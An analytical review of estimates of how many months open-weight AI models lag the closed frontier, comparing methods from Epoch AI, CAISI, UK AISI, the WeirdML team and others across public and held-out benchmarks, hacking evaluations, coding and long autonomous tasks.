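Both estimates resolve uncertainty in the follower's favor, but they calculate the lag differently. In May 2026 Epoch AI averaged the lag over days. In October it plotted the frontier and the best open-weight models as two lines, measured the horizontal distance between them at each ECI level, and averaged those distances. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having reached a level if the difference from the earlier leader was not statistically significant.

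DeepSeek-V2 shows how much the start date matters. It came out on 7 May 2024 with an ECI of 125, against 126 for GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted it as catching up about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The May 2026 method would instead count from the date another model took the lead from GPT-4. In Epoch AI's later series, Claude 3 Opus did so on 29 February 2024. If DeepSeek-V2 counts as level with GPT-4, its lag under the May 2026 method is therefore at most 68 days.

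The two results are compatible because the October method measures how long open-weight models took to reach a given level, while the May method measures how far they were from the frontier. Open-weight models took 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, but the frontier had barely moved by then, so DeepSeek-V2 was close to the best closed models when it came out.

The benefit of the doubt could also remove the gap. In the October scores, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 128.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader at the time, had 130.0. Epoch AI described the two as on par until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Without the benefit of the doubt, Llama trailed by 71 days, counting from the release of GPT-4o, the first closed model to reach its score. Raschka found the same lag for Llama on the Progress Index.

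The two score gaps are even harder to compare than the two lags, because the scale changed between the estimates. Epoch AI likened its October gap of 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which was then about 6 points. In the May 2026 table, the same two models are less than 3 points apart. One likely reason is a change in how the index treats a model's settings, such as how long it may reason. The October table scores each setting separately, while the May table gives each model one score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index now takes each model's best result on each benchmark across all settings.

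Epoch AI calls its 2026 estimate of a four-month lag slightly longer than its earlier estimate of three months. The difference is too small to be evidence of a growing lag, because four months lies well inside the October interval and the change of method alone could have produced the difference.

### Why the lag may be longer than four months

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May estimate may be too low. One is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. The ECI draws largely on public results, so it would overrate such models. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which guards against developers reporting only their best results, but not against developers tuning a model to a known test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation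 (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, applies the same kind of statistics to a set of tests that includes private ones.

The other reason is that some models have no score. Epoch AI can only score a model with enough public benchmark results, which leaves out the closed laboratories' unreleased models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also has no ECI in the May table, even though it was released on 1 August 2025. If it would have scored 151.6 or more, the gap when Kimi K2.6 was released was 8.6 months instead of 5.0.

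Missing scores for follower models have the opposite effect, making the lag look too long. Epoch AI warned of this in October 2025, when it did not yet have enough results for two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. In May 2026 the most important open-weight model without a score was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Epoch AI has since scored at 149.2. Including it would not have changed the May estimate, because it scored lower than Kimi K2.6 and came out four days later.

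## Why held-out tests show a longer lag

Epoch AI warned that its estimate for early 2026 might be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on held-out benchmarks than on public ones. The owner of a held-out benchmark keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. In May 2026, the team that maintains WeirdML found that open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on held-out tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. The same month, CAISI put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using a suite that included two held-out tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about two months behind.

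### Seventeen benchmarks, eight of them held-out

The WeirdML team used nine public benchmarks and eight held-out ones, and took almost all the scores from Epoch AI's collection. The public group includes GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and the mock AIME. The held-out group includes WeirdML itself, FrontierMath, METR's measurements of task length, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

On each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. The team dates each lag to the open-weight model's release and leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark,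 the team counts only one of those lags. That left about 110 lags, and the team drew a smoothed curve through each group. Both curves show the lag growing since January 2025. The groups have no benchmark in common, so the team takes the similar trend as a sign that public tests still provide useful information, even if they understate the lag.

No benchmark has scores for every model. As with the other methods, a missing open-weight model can make the lag look too long, and a missing closed model can make it look too short. The team therefore rejected a threshold whenever an important untested model would probably have changed the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements and recorded its reasons. The team overruled some of the judgements, but only to restore thresholds that Claude had rejected.

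This safeguard matters more for held-out tests. Anyone can run a public test on a new open-weight model, but only the owner can run a held-out one, and an owner with limited time may test only the best-known releases.

The clocks also measure something slightly different from the lag D − T in the earlier sections. In this invented example, the model is the first open-weight model to take the test.

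| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | January | 32% |
| Closed model B | April | 41% |
| Closed model C | July | 52% |
| Open-weight model | October | 43% |

The first closed model to score at least 43% was C, so the earlier method puts the open-weight model three months behind. But it is also the first open-weight model to reach the lower thresholds. It reached those at 30% and below nine months after A did, and those at 35% and 40% six months after B did, so the average lag is seven and a half months. The team's real data include a lag of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, though the team acknowledges that the model itself was less far behind.

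On any one test, the clock method cannot give a shorter lag than D − T, because closed models reach a low threshold no later than a high one. Held-out questions therefore may not explain the whole difference between the 8 to 10 months and the five months for Kimi K2.6 on the ECI. The team used the same clocks for both groups, so the difference of about four months between them is more informative than either figure. Even that difference may be somewhat too large, because if owners of held-out tests try fewer open-weight models, each one they try will stop more old clocks at once.

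### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it against three closed American models on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were held-out. One was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation calls semi-private, because a few outside parties may have seen them. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI also built the hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, but *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its later report on another open-weight model, describes that test as public.

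| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Held-out | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
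| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined the results using one-parameter item response theory, weighting the five domains equally. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of 28 points.

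On this scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 20% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of nearly 80%. Allowing for the margins of error on both scores, and assuming the errors are independent, the factor is between 11 and 18.

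The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task. The gap between the scores in the table is smaller because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties. On the hacking test, where the gap is widest, 71% against 32% is a fivefold difference in odds. Suppose half the tasks on a test are easy and half are hard, and V4 Pro solves 90% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. With odds 14 times as good on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve about 99% and 22%. The totals would be 46% and 61%, which is less than a twofold difference in odds.

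The eight months come instead from CAISI's finding that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days, or 8.5 months, earlier. The trend lines that CAISI fitted through the best American and the best Chinese models are also roughly eight months apart. Most of the 460-point gap opened recently, rather than steadily over those eight months. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 999, so the last 261 points appeared between February and the release of GPT-5.5 in April.

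### What DeepSeek reported

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, which put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own technical report for the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a longer lag of about three to six months. It bases this on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

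The developer and the government testers disagree less than the figures of two and eight months suggest. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), even calls DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. That is generous, since seven months is outside the range, whose midpoint is four and a half.

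Epoch AI's index, which is built largely from public benchmarks, is consistent with CAISI's result for V4 Pro. It gives the model an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. By the scores in the previous section, GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach that level, which makes the lag 8.5 months. The five-month lag in the previous section was for Kimi K2.6, which scores higher on the ECI. Held-out questions therefore can't explain all of the difference between CAISI's headline figure and Epoch AI's. Part of it must come from the choice of model and from the 5% rule that lowered Epoch AI's average from six months to four.

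### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a similar pattern in its earlier evaluations. NIST announced the first of these in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance test. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

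In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released the month before, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 93% to GPT-5's 92% on a mathematics contest. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 74%.

The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 tests Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability falls roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months.

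The drop in lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is poor evidence of catching up, because the July results include no scores for ARC-AGI-2. That was one of V4 Pro's weakest tests and the only abstract reasoning test among the nine used in May.

### The argument, premise by premise

People who trust held-out tests more than public ones reason roughly as follows.

1. Developers cannot train on questions that they have never seen, so training cannot have inflated a score on a held-out test.
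2. Followers trail the leaders by more on held-out tests than on public ones.
3. They do so because followers gain more than leaders from training aimed at public tests.

If all this is true, lags measured on public tests are too short.

Training can raise a public score in two ways. One is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data, perhaps by accident, since people discuss and copy public tests across the web. The other is training to the test, in which a developer trains the model on similar tasks or keeps adjusting it until its score rises. The WeirdML team suspects a combination of the two among open-weight developers, who may not be fully filtering benchmark questions out of their data.

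The third premise is the hardest to establish because it requires followers to gain more from training to the test than leaders do. Leading companies also report benchmark scores and have reasons to raise them. If training to the test added five points to everybody's score, the lag would hardly change. Neither the WeirdML team nor CAISI looked at anyone's training data. They infer the cause from the pattern of scores, so their inference depends on ruling out other causes of the same pattern.

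A developer can also make a model look better without any unusual training by choosing which results to publish. This could explain much of the difference between DeepSeek's report and CAISI's evaluation, since DeepSeek's report omits ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test. But it does not explain why a follower would do better on public tests that somebody else picked and ran.

### Leading developers may have seen some held-out questions

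A held-out test is less private for a closed model than for an open-weight one. To test a closed model, the test's owner normally has to send the questions to a service that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The owner can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so its developer never sees the questions. Each test of a closed model therefore gives its developer some opportunity to collect the questions, though that doesn't mean the developer trains on them.

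The WeirdML team checked where its scores came from and found two clear cases of exposure, both involving closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and the ARC-AGI tests had passed through closed developers' services. If exposure raised any scores, the closed models reached the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag on those tests is too long. In that case, Premise 1 fails for the leaders, and part of the difference between the two groups of benchmarks is not caused by followers training on public tests.

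PortBench is less open to this objection. CAISI built it recently and describes it as uncontaminated, and both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did much worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6. The WeirdML team considers WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tasks clean, meaning that one independent group ran every model in the same way. The team charts individual lags on each of these three tests but drew no combined curve for them, which would have helped show how much the leaks matter.

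Keeping test questions secret also protects a test less than premise 1 suggests. It prevents contamination, but a developer can still write thousands of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI and train on those. If followers do this more than leaders, even held-out tests understate the lag.

### Badly hosted models

Test owners who want to keep their questions private may not want to send them to the developer of a Chinese open-weight model. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI instead use other companies that host the model and promise not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes have bugs or unsuitable settings that make the model perform slightly worse, which can be hard to notice. Testers can compare several hosts, but that won't reveal a fault they all share. Closed models don't run on these hosts, so any drop in performance makes the measured lag longer. This especially affects held-out tests,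 where testers have the most reason to avoid the developer's own service.

CAISI avoided the problem by hosting V4 Pro itself on rented cloud hardware, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, a score that a serious fault in the setup would probably have lowered. V4 Pro still trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, so poor outside hosting cannot fully explain weak scores on held-out tests.

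The check is weaker evidence about tasks with many steps. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas on PortBench a model works as an agent with a limited budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and budget, but some models may suit that software better than others. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and suggests the instructions, the agent software and the budget as likely reasons. Small choices in test setup can affect scores even on plain questions. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the answer format that Z.ai recommends.

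UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were released, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

### Different questions or different skills

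The held-out and public tests also differ in content. Many of the public tests in the WeirdML team's comparison cover school mathematics, general knowledge or science questions, while many of the held-out ones involve visual puzzles, research mathematics or long computer tasks. If the trailing models are weaker at the held-out kinds of task, they will trail by more on those tests even if nobody has trained on the public ones.

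The team tried to separate the two explanations by sorting its benchmarks by type of skill. Reasoning clearly had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were held-out, so the comparison could not show whether the skill or the secrecy caused it. The team thinks secrecy probably mattered more, but says it has too little data to conclude much about the skill categories.

The two groups also differ in who measured the scores. Most results on GSM8K and on MMLU, an older knowledge test, come from the developers. Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, accepts submissions from developers and others. Only three of the nine public benchmarks, all three run by Epoch AI, fully met the team's standard for independent and comparable scores. On a public test, a follower that reports its own results generously can seem to catch up sooner than it did, which would also make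 the lag look shorter than on held-out tests, where followers can't do this. Independent testing would fix that problem even if the questions stayed public.

CAISI's table allows a closer comparison because CAISI ran all the tests itself. On the last six benchmarks in the table, V4 Pro averages 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the two held-out benchmarks, V4 Pro is 16 and 17 points behind. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained to the public tests.

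But V4 Pro is also 14 points behind on the hacking test, which is public. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks, so it is less certain than the others. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI, also does worse on nearly the same tests. It averages 85% on the last six benchmarks, just under Opus 4.6, but is 14 points behind on the hacking test and 19 on PortBench. Few people would attribute that pattern to OpenAI being a follower that games public tests.

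A simpler explanation for both models' results is that the six benchmarks are easy enough for a good model and an excellent one to both score near the top, while the hacking test and PortBench are hard enough to separate them. This doesn't rule out that DeepSeek trained to the public tests, because OpenAI may train its small models towards public tests too. But a sharp drop from public to held-out scores is weak evidence of training to the test unless the two tests are about equally hard and require the same skills.

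The best way to find out would be to write new questions by the same method as an old public test, keep them private, and give both versions to leaders and followers. If followers lost more points than leaders on the new version, that would directly support the third premise. Without such a test, the four-month difference between the WeirdML team's two groups is better treated as a rough upper limit on how much training to public tests shortens the measured lag. Leaks to closed developers, faulty hosting and harder skills would also widen that difference, by amounts nobody has measured.

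### A referee from one side

CAISI is part of the US government, and the leading companies are American. The government has not presented CAISI's results neutrally. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI has since been renamed, and its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

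CAISI's main defence against any charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. That rules out running thirty tests and keeping the nine on which DeepSeek did worst. But the suite's designers could still have favoured skills in which they already knew American models were strong. Hacking and software engineering, which had produced the largest gaps in September 2025, are two of the five domains in the May 2026 score, though they are also obvious things for a security agency to test.

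The commitment covers the overall score but not every chart in the report. One chart contrasts CAISI's results with DeepSeek's by showing the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged. Because both sets were selected, the chart exaggerates the disagreement. The eight-month figure uses the full suite, including the mathematics contests on which V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6.

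Whatever its motives, CAISI does not seem to have exaggerated the lag. It has published findings that favour Chinese models, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. More important, other testers have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. CAISI judged the same model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so its estimate is at the short end of UK AISI's range. The two institutes work together and their countries are allies, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Epoch AI's score for V4 Pro is a better check, and it implies a lag of about eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate.

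### From tests to real work

The WeirdML team suggests that the lag in real work is probably even longer than the lag on held-out tests, but says this is speculation and not based much on the data.

The reasoning extends the third premise. Developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, if only because tasks a computer can check are convenient for both training and testing. This training also raises scores on held-out tests somewhat, so those tests also overrate models whose developers concentrate on such tasks. The large closed laboratories probably have more varied data and more business customers, whose complaints show where a model fails, and they may care relatively less about benchmark scores. Open-weight developers do not automatically learn how people use the copies they download.

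All of this is plausible, but each step is a guess about how companies behave. Real work also includes many easy tasks that leading and trailing models both do well, and for those a lag of several months may make no practical difference.

DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro on what it calls real-world tasks, which cover Chinese writing, search, white-collar work and coding. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the company's internal evaluation of agent tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so by DeepSeek's own measurement V4 Pro was at least five months behind on these agent tasks.

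## How the lag differs between kinds of task

A single open-weight model's lag can differ by months between kinds of task. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any model, open-weight or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding work. But AISI found that in a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got no further than a closed model almost seven months older.

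Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 show a similar spread. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Hacking takes up most of this section because it is the dangerous capability with the most lag estimates.

### Short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack

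AISI's July 2026 study is especially useful because it tested the same models on both short and long tasks. The short tasks were 70 separate exercises. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4 Pro lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight and a half months.

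The long task, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged the leading closed models by more than seven months on this task.

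A somewhat better result on the simulated network would have cut GLM-5.2's lag from almost seven months to four, because only one step in Anthropic's series, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, separates the two figures. AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks, but it has only a few and treats this evidence as weaker than that from the 70 short tasks.

AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from these comparisons. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks its setup slightly underrates open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

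### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on exploit development

CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six months overall.

The score gap was still wide, because the frontier had jumped in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit from 41 known flaws in browser software. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. The top two models ranked in a different order on each test, so even hacking involves more than one skill.

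UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later in July. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score was three points higher than CAISI had reported earlier that month, so K3's eight-point lead may be somewhat uncertain. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts and averaged about step 15 in the other nine. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders and was built with a route through it, and the model starts with access. A completed run therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly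 defended systems once it has access to them.

The two institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months, but their scores imply a minimum. GPT-5.5 had passed 32% on ExploitBench by the end of April, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so K3 was at least about three months behind on that test.

### A lag measured in hours of human work

Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long they take. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, the best models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, and the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

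The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

The lag depends on how much computation the testers allow. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget went from two million to ten million. That gain equals ten months of progress on the study's trend. If trailing models gain less from a bigger budget than leading models do, their lag will be longer in tests with bigger budgets.

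### Conflicting figures for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag range from zero to seven months.

- Z.ai's own tests gave it the best score of any model on CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. On that test it had no lag.
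- CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier in September, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in software security.
- Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. It scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier, as reported by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

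Anthropic's results fit CAISI's figure. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which had become available in April. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. The two-point difference could easily be chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up, so the result supports its own decision, but CAISI separately estimated a similar lag.

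CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch AI's of six to seven may differ partly because they count to different dates. Six to seven months before the August launch was January or February, when the best closed models were about as good as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI published its estimate in October, and six to seven months before that was March or April. Mythos Preview came out in April. If Epoch AI counted to October, its estimate is equivalent to a lag of four to five months at the August launch, which nearly agrees with CAISI's.

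Lbath and colleagues made their own estimate from twelve security benchmarks. They fitted parallel lines to the scores of the closed and open-weight models that had set records since 2024, and found the lines about eight months apart, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. Because this method treats the lag as constant, the eight months are an average since 2024, including the period in which AISI measured 6 to 10 months. They do not show how far behind the best open-weight model was in late 2026.

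| Tester | Test | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| AISI | Simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 |
| CAISI, July | Several hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks timed by experts | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| CAISI, September | Hacking assessment | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
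| Barry, for Epoch AI | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve benchmarks | Record-setters since 2024 | About 8 |

### Finding flaws in real software

Lbath and colleagues also looked for documented cases in which AI systems found flaws in real software without human help. The first system whose reports were mostly valid appeared around June 2025, and the first one running on an open-weight model appeared 9.9 months later. For systems whose reports were valid as often as an expert's, the delay was 13.7 months. These figures rest on few cases, and leaving out the earliest source at either end can change the 9.9-month delay to anywhere from 7.8 to 15.9 months.

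Lbath and colleagues call these delays upper bounds because they include the time it takes someone to build a system around a model, run it and publish the results. The 13.7-month delay ends in October 2026 with a study that used DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights had been out since April. Counting only to April would cut the delay to about eight months. That is probably too short, since the closed system at the start of the count also ran on a model that was already out.

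The evidence on fixing flaws is thinner. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 10 to 12 months behind, but they had to infer this from benchmarks and indirect evidence.

### Coding

Several measures of coding show short lags. On Code Arena WebDev, people choose the better of two models' answers to the same web-development request without knowing which model wrote which. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* gives the ratings on 26 April 2026 as 1,565 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1,548 for Opus 4.6, 1,534 for the open-weight GLM-5.1 and 1,529 for Kimi K2.6. The 14-point difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 means that people would prefer Opus 4.6 about 52% of the time. If Opus 4.6, from February, was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.1's rating, the lag was about two months.

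GLM-5.2 was second on the same leaderboard when it came out in June. Dborin also puts the lag on the Artificial Analysis coding index at only one or two months.

GLM-5.2 was weaker on some other tasks. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model was about ten points behind Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on one test of using software tools but fell well behind on another.

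The short coding lags may not hold for all coding. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out test of rewriting programs, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8. Many web development requests are probably easy enough for both models to do well, and a visitor judging a finished page may not notice errors in the code behind it, while PortBench runs hidden checks on the whole program. Someone choosing a model to build web pages can reasonably rely on the short lag, but the evidence for large programming jobs is mixed, with GLM-5.2 ahead on PostTrainBench and well behind on PortBench.

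### Visual and spatial reasoning

Epoch AI tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos of partly built IKEA furniture, taken during three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

If progress was steady, the frontier gained about five points a month, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of more than 35 points. Progress this fast makes the lag easier to measure, because an error of a few points in a model's score shifts the estimated lag by only a few weeks. But the test is small and covers one narrow activity. If each photo counts as one question, chance could move a mid-range score by six or seven points, which is more than a month of progress.

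### Long autonomous tasks

METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. In a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 had about the same autonomous abilities as the frontier models of late 2024. That is a lag of roughly 5 to 9 months, depending on the models compared, and is close to AISI's 6 to 10 months for hacking in the same year.

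METR has no comparable result for the open-weight models of 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists updates through May 2026, but the last open-weight model among them is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR has since moved to a new set of tasks, in which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Each measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks.

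METR's tasks are also becoming too easy for the leading models. When it added Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could still measure when a trailing model reaches an eight-hour horizon, but it couldn't reliably measure the gap between two models that are both above 16 hours.

### Why long tasks might show a longer lag

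One possible reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose a leading model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a follower 97%. Over 32 steps with no chance to recover from a mistake, the leader succeeds 72% of the time (0.99³²) and the follower 38% (0.97³²).

This widens the score gap but does not by itself lengthen the time lag. If the leader of four months ago also got 97% of steps right, it would have completed 38% of the long tasks, and the follower would be four months behind on both kinds of task. Yet GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. If that difference is not noise, the likely explanations are that the short tasks are too coarse to reveal a small weakness that 32 steps magnify, or that the network requires something the short tasks do not test.

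The security firm Irregular favours the second explanation. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios, and open-ended research on real software. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a scenario but never completed one. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one in Irregular's tests, though it had no confirmed success in open-ended research. Irregular concludes that open-weight models have most of the basic knowledge but lack the reliability to keep track of a long operation, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result.

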